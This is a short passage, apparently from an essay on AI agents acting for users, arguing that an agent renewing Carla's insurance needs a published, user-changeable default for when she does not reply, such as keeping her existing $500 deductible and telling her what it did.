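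Even a good standard of that kind needs a rule for when Carla doesn't reply. If her cover ends at midnight, the agent could keep her existing $500 deductible, tell her what it did and choose terms that let her switch later. A developer can publish that rule in advance, and Carla can change it. The rule is a practical default, and it doesn't show that she prefers that deductible, which she has only because she happened to use her insurer's website last year.
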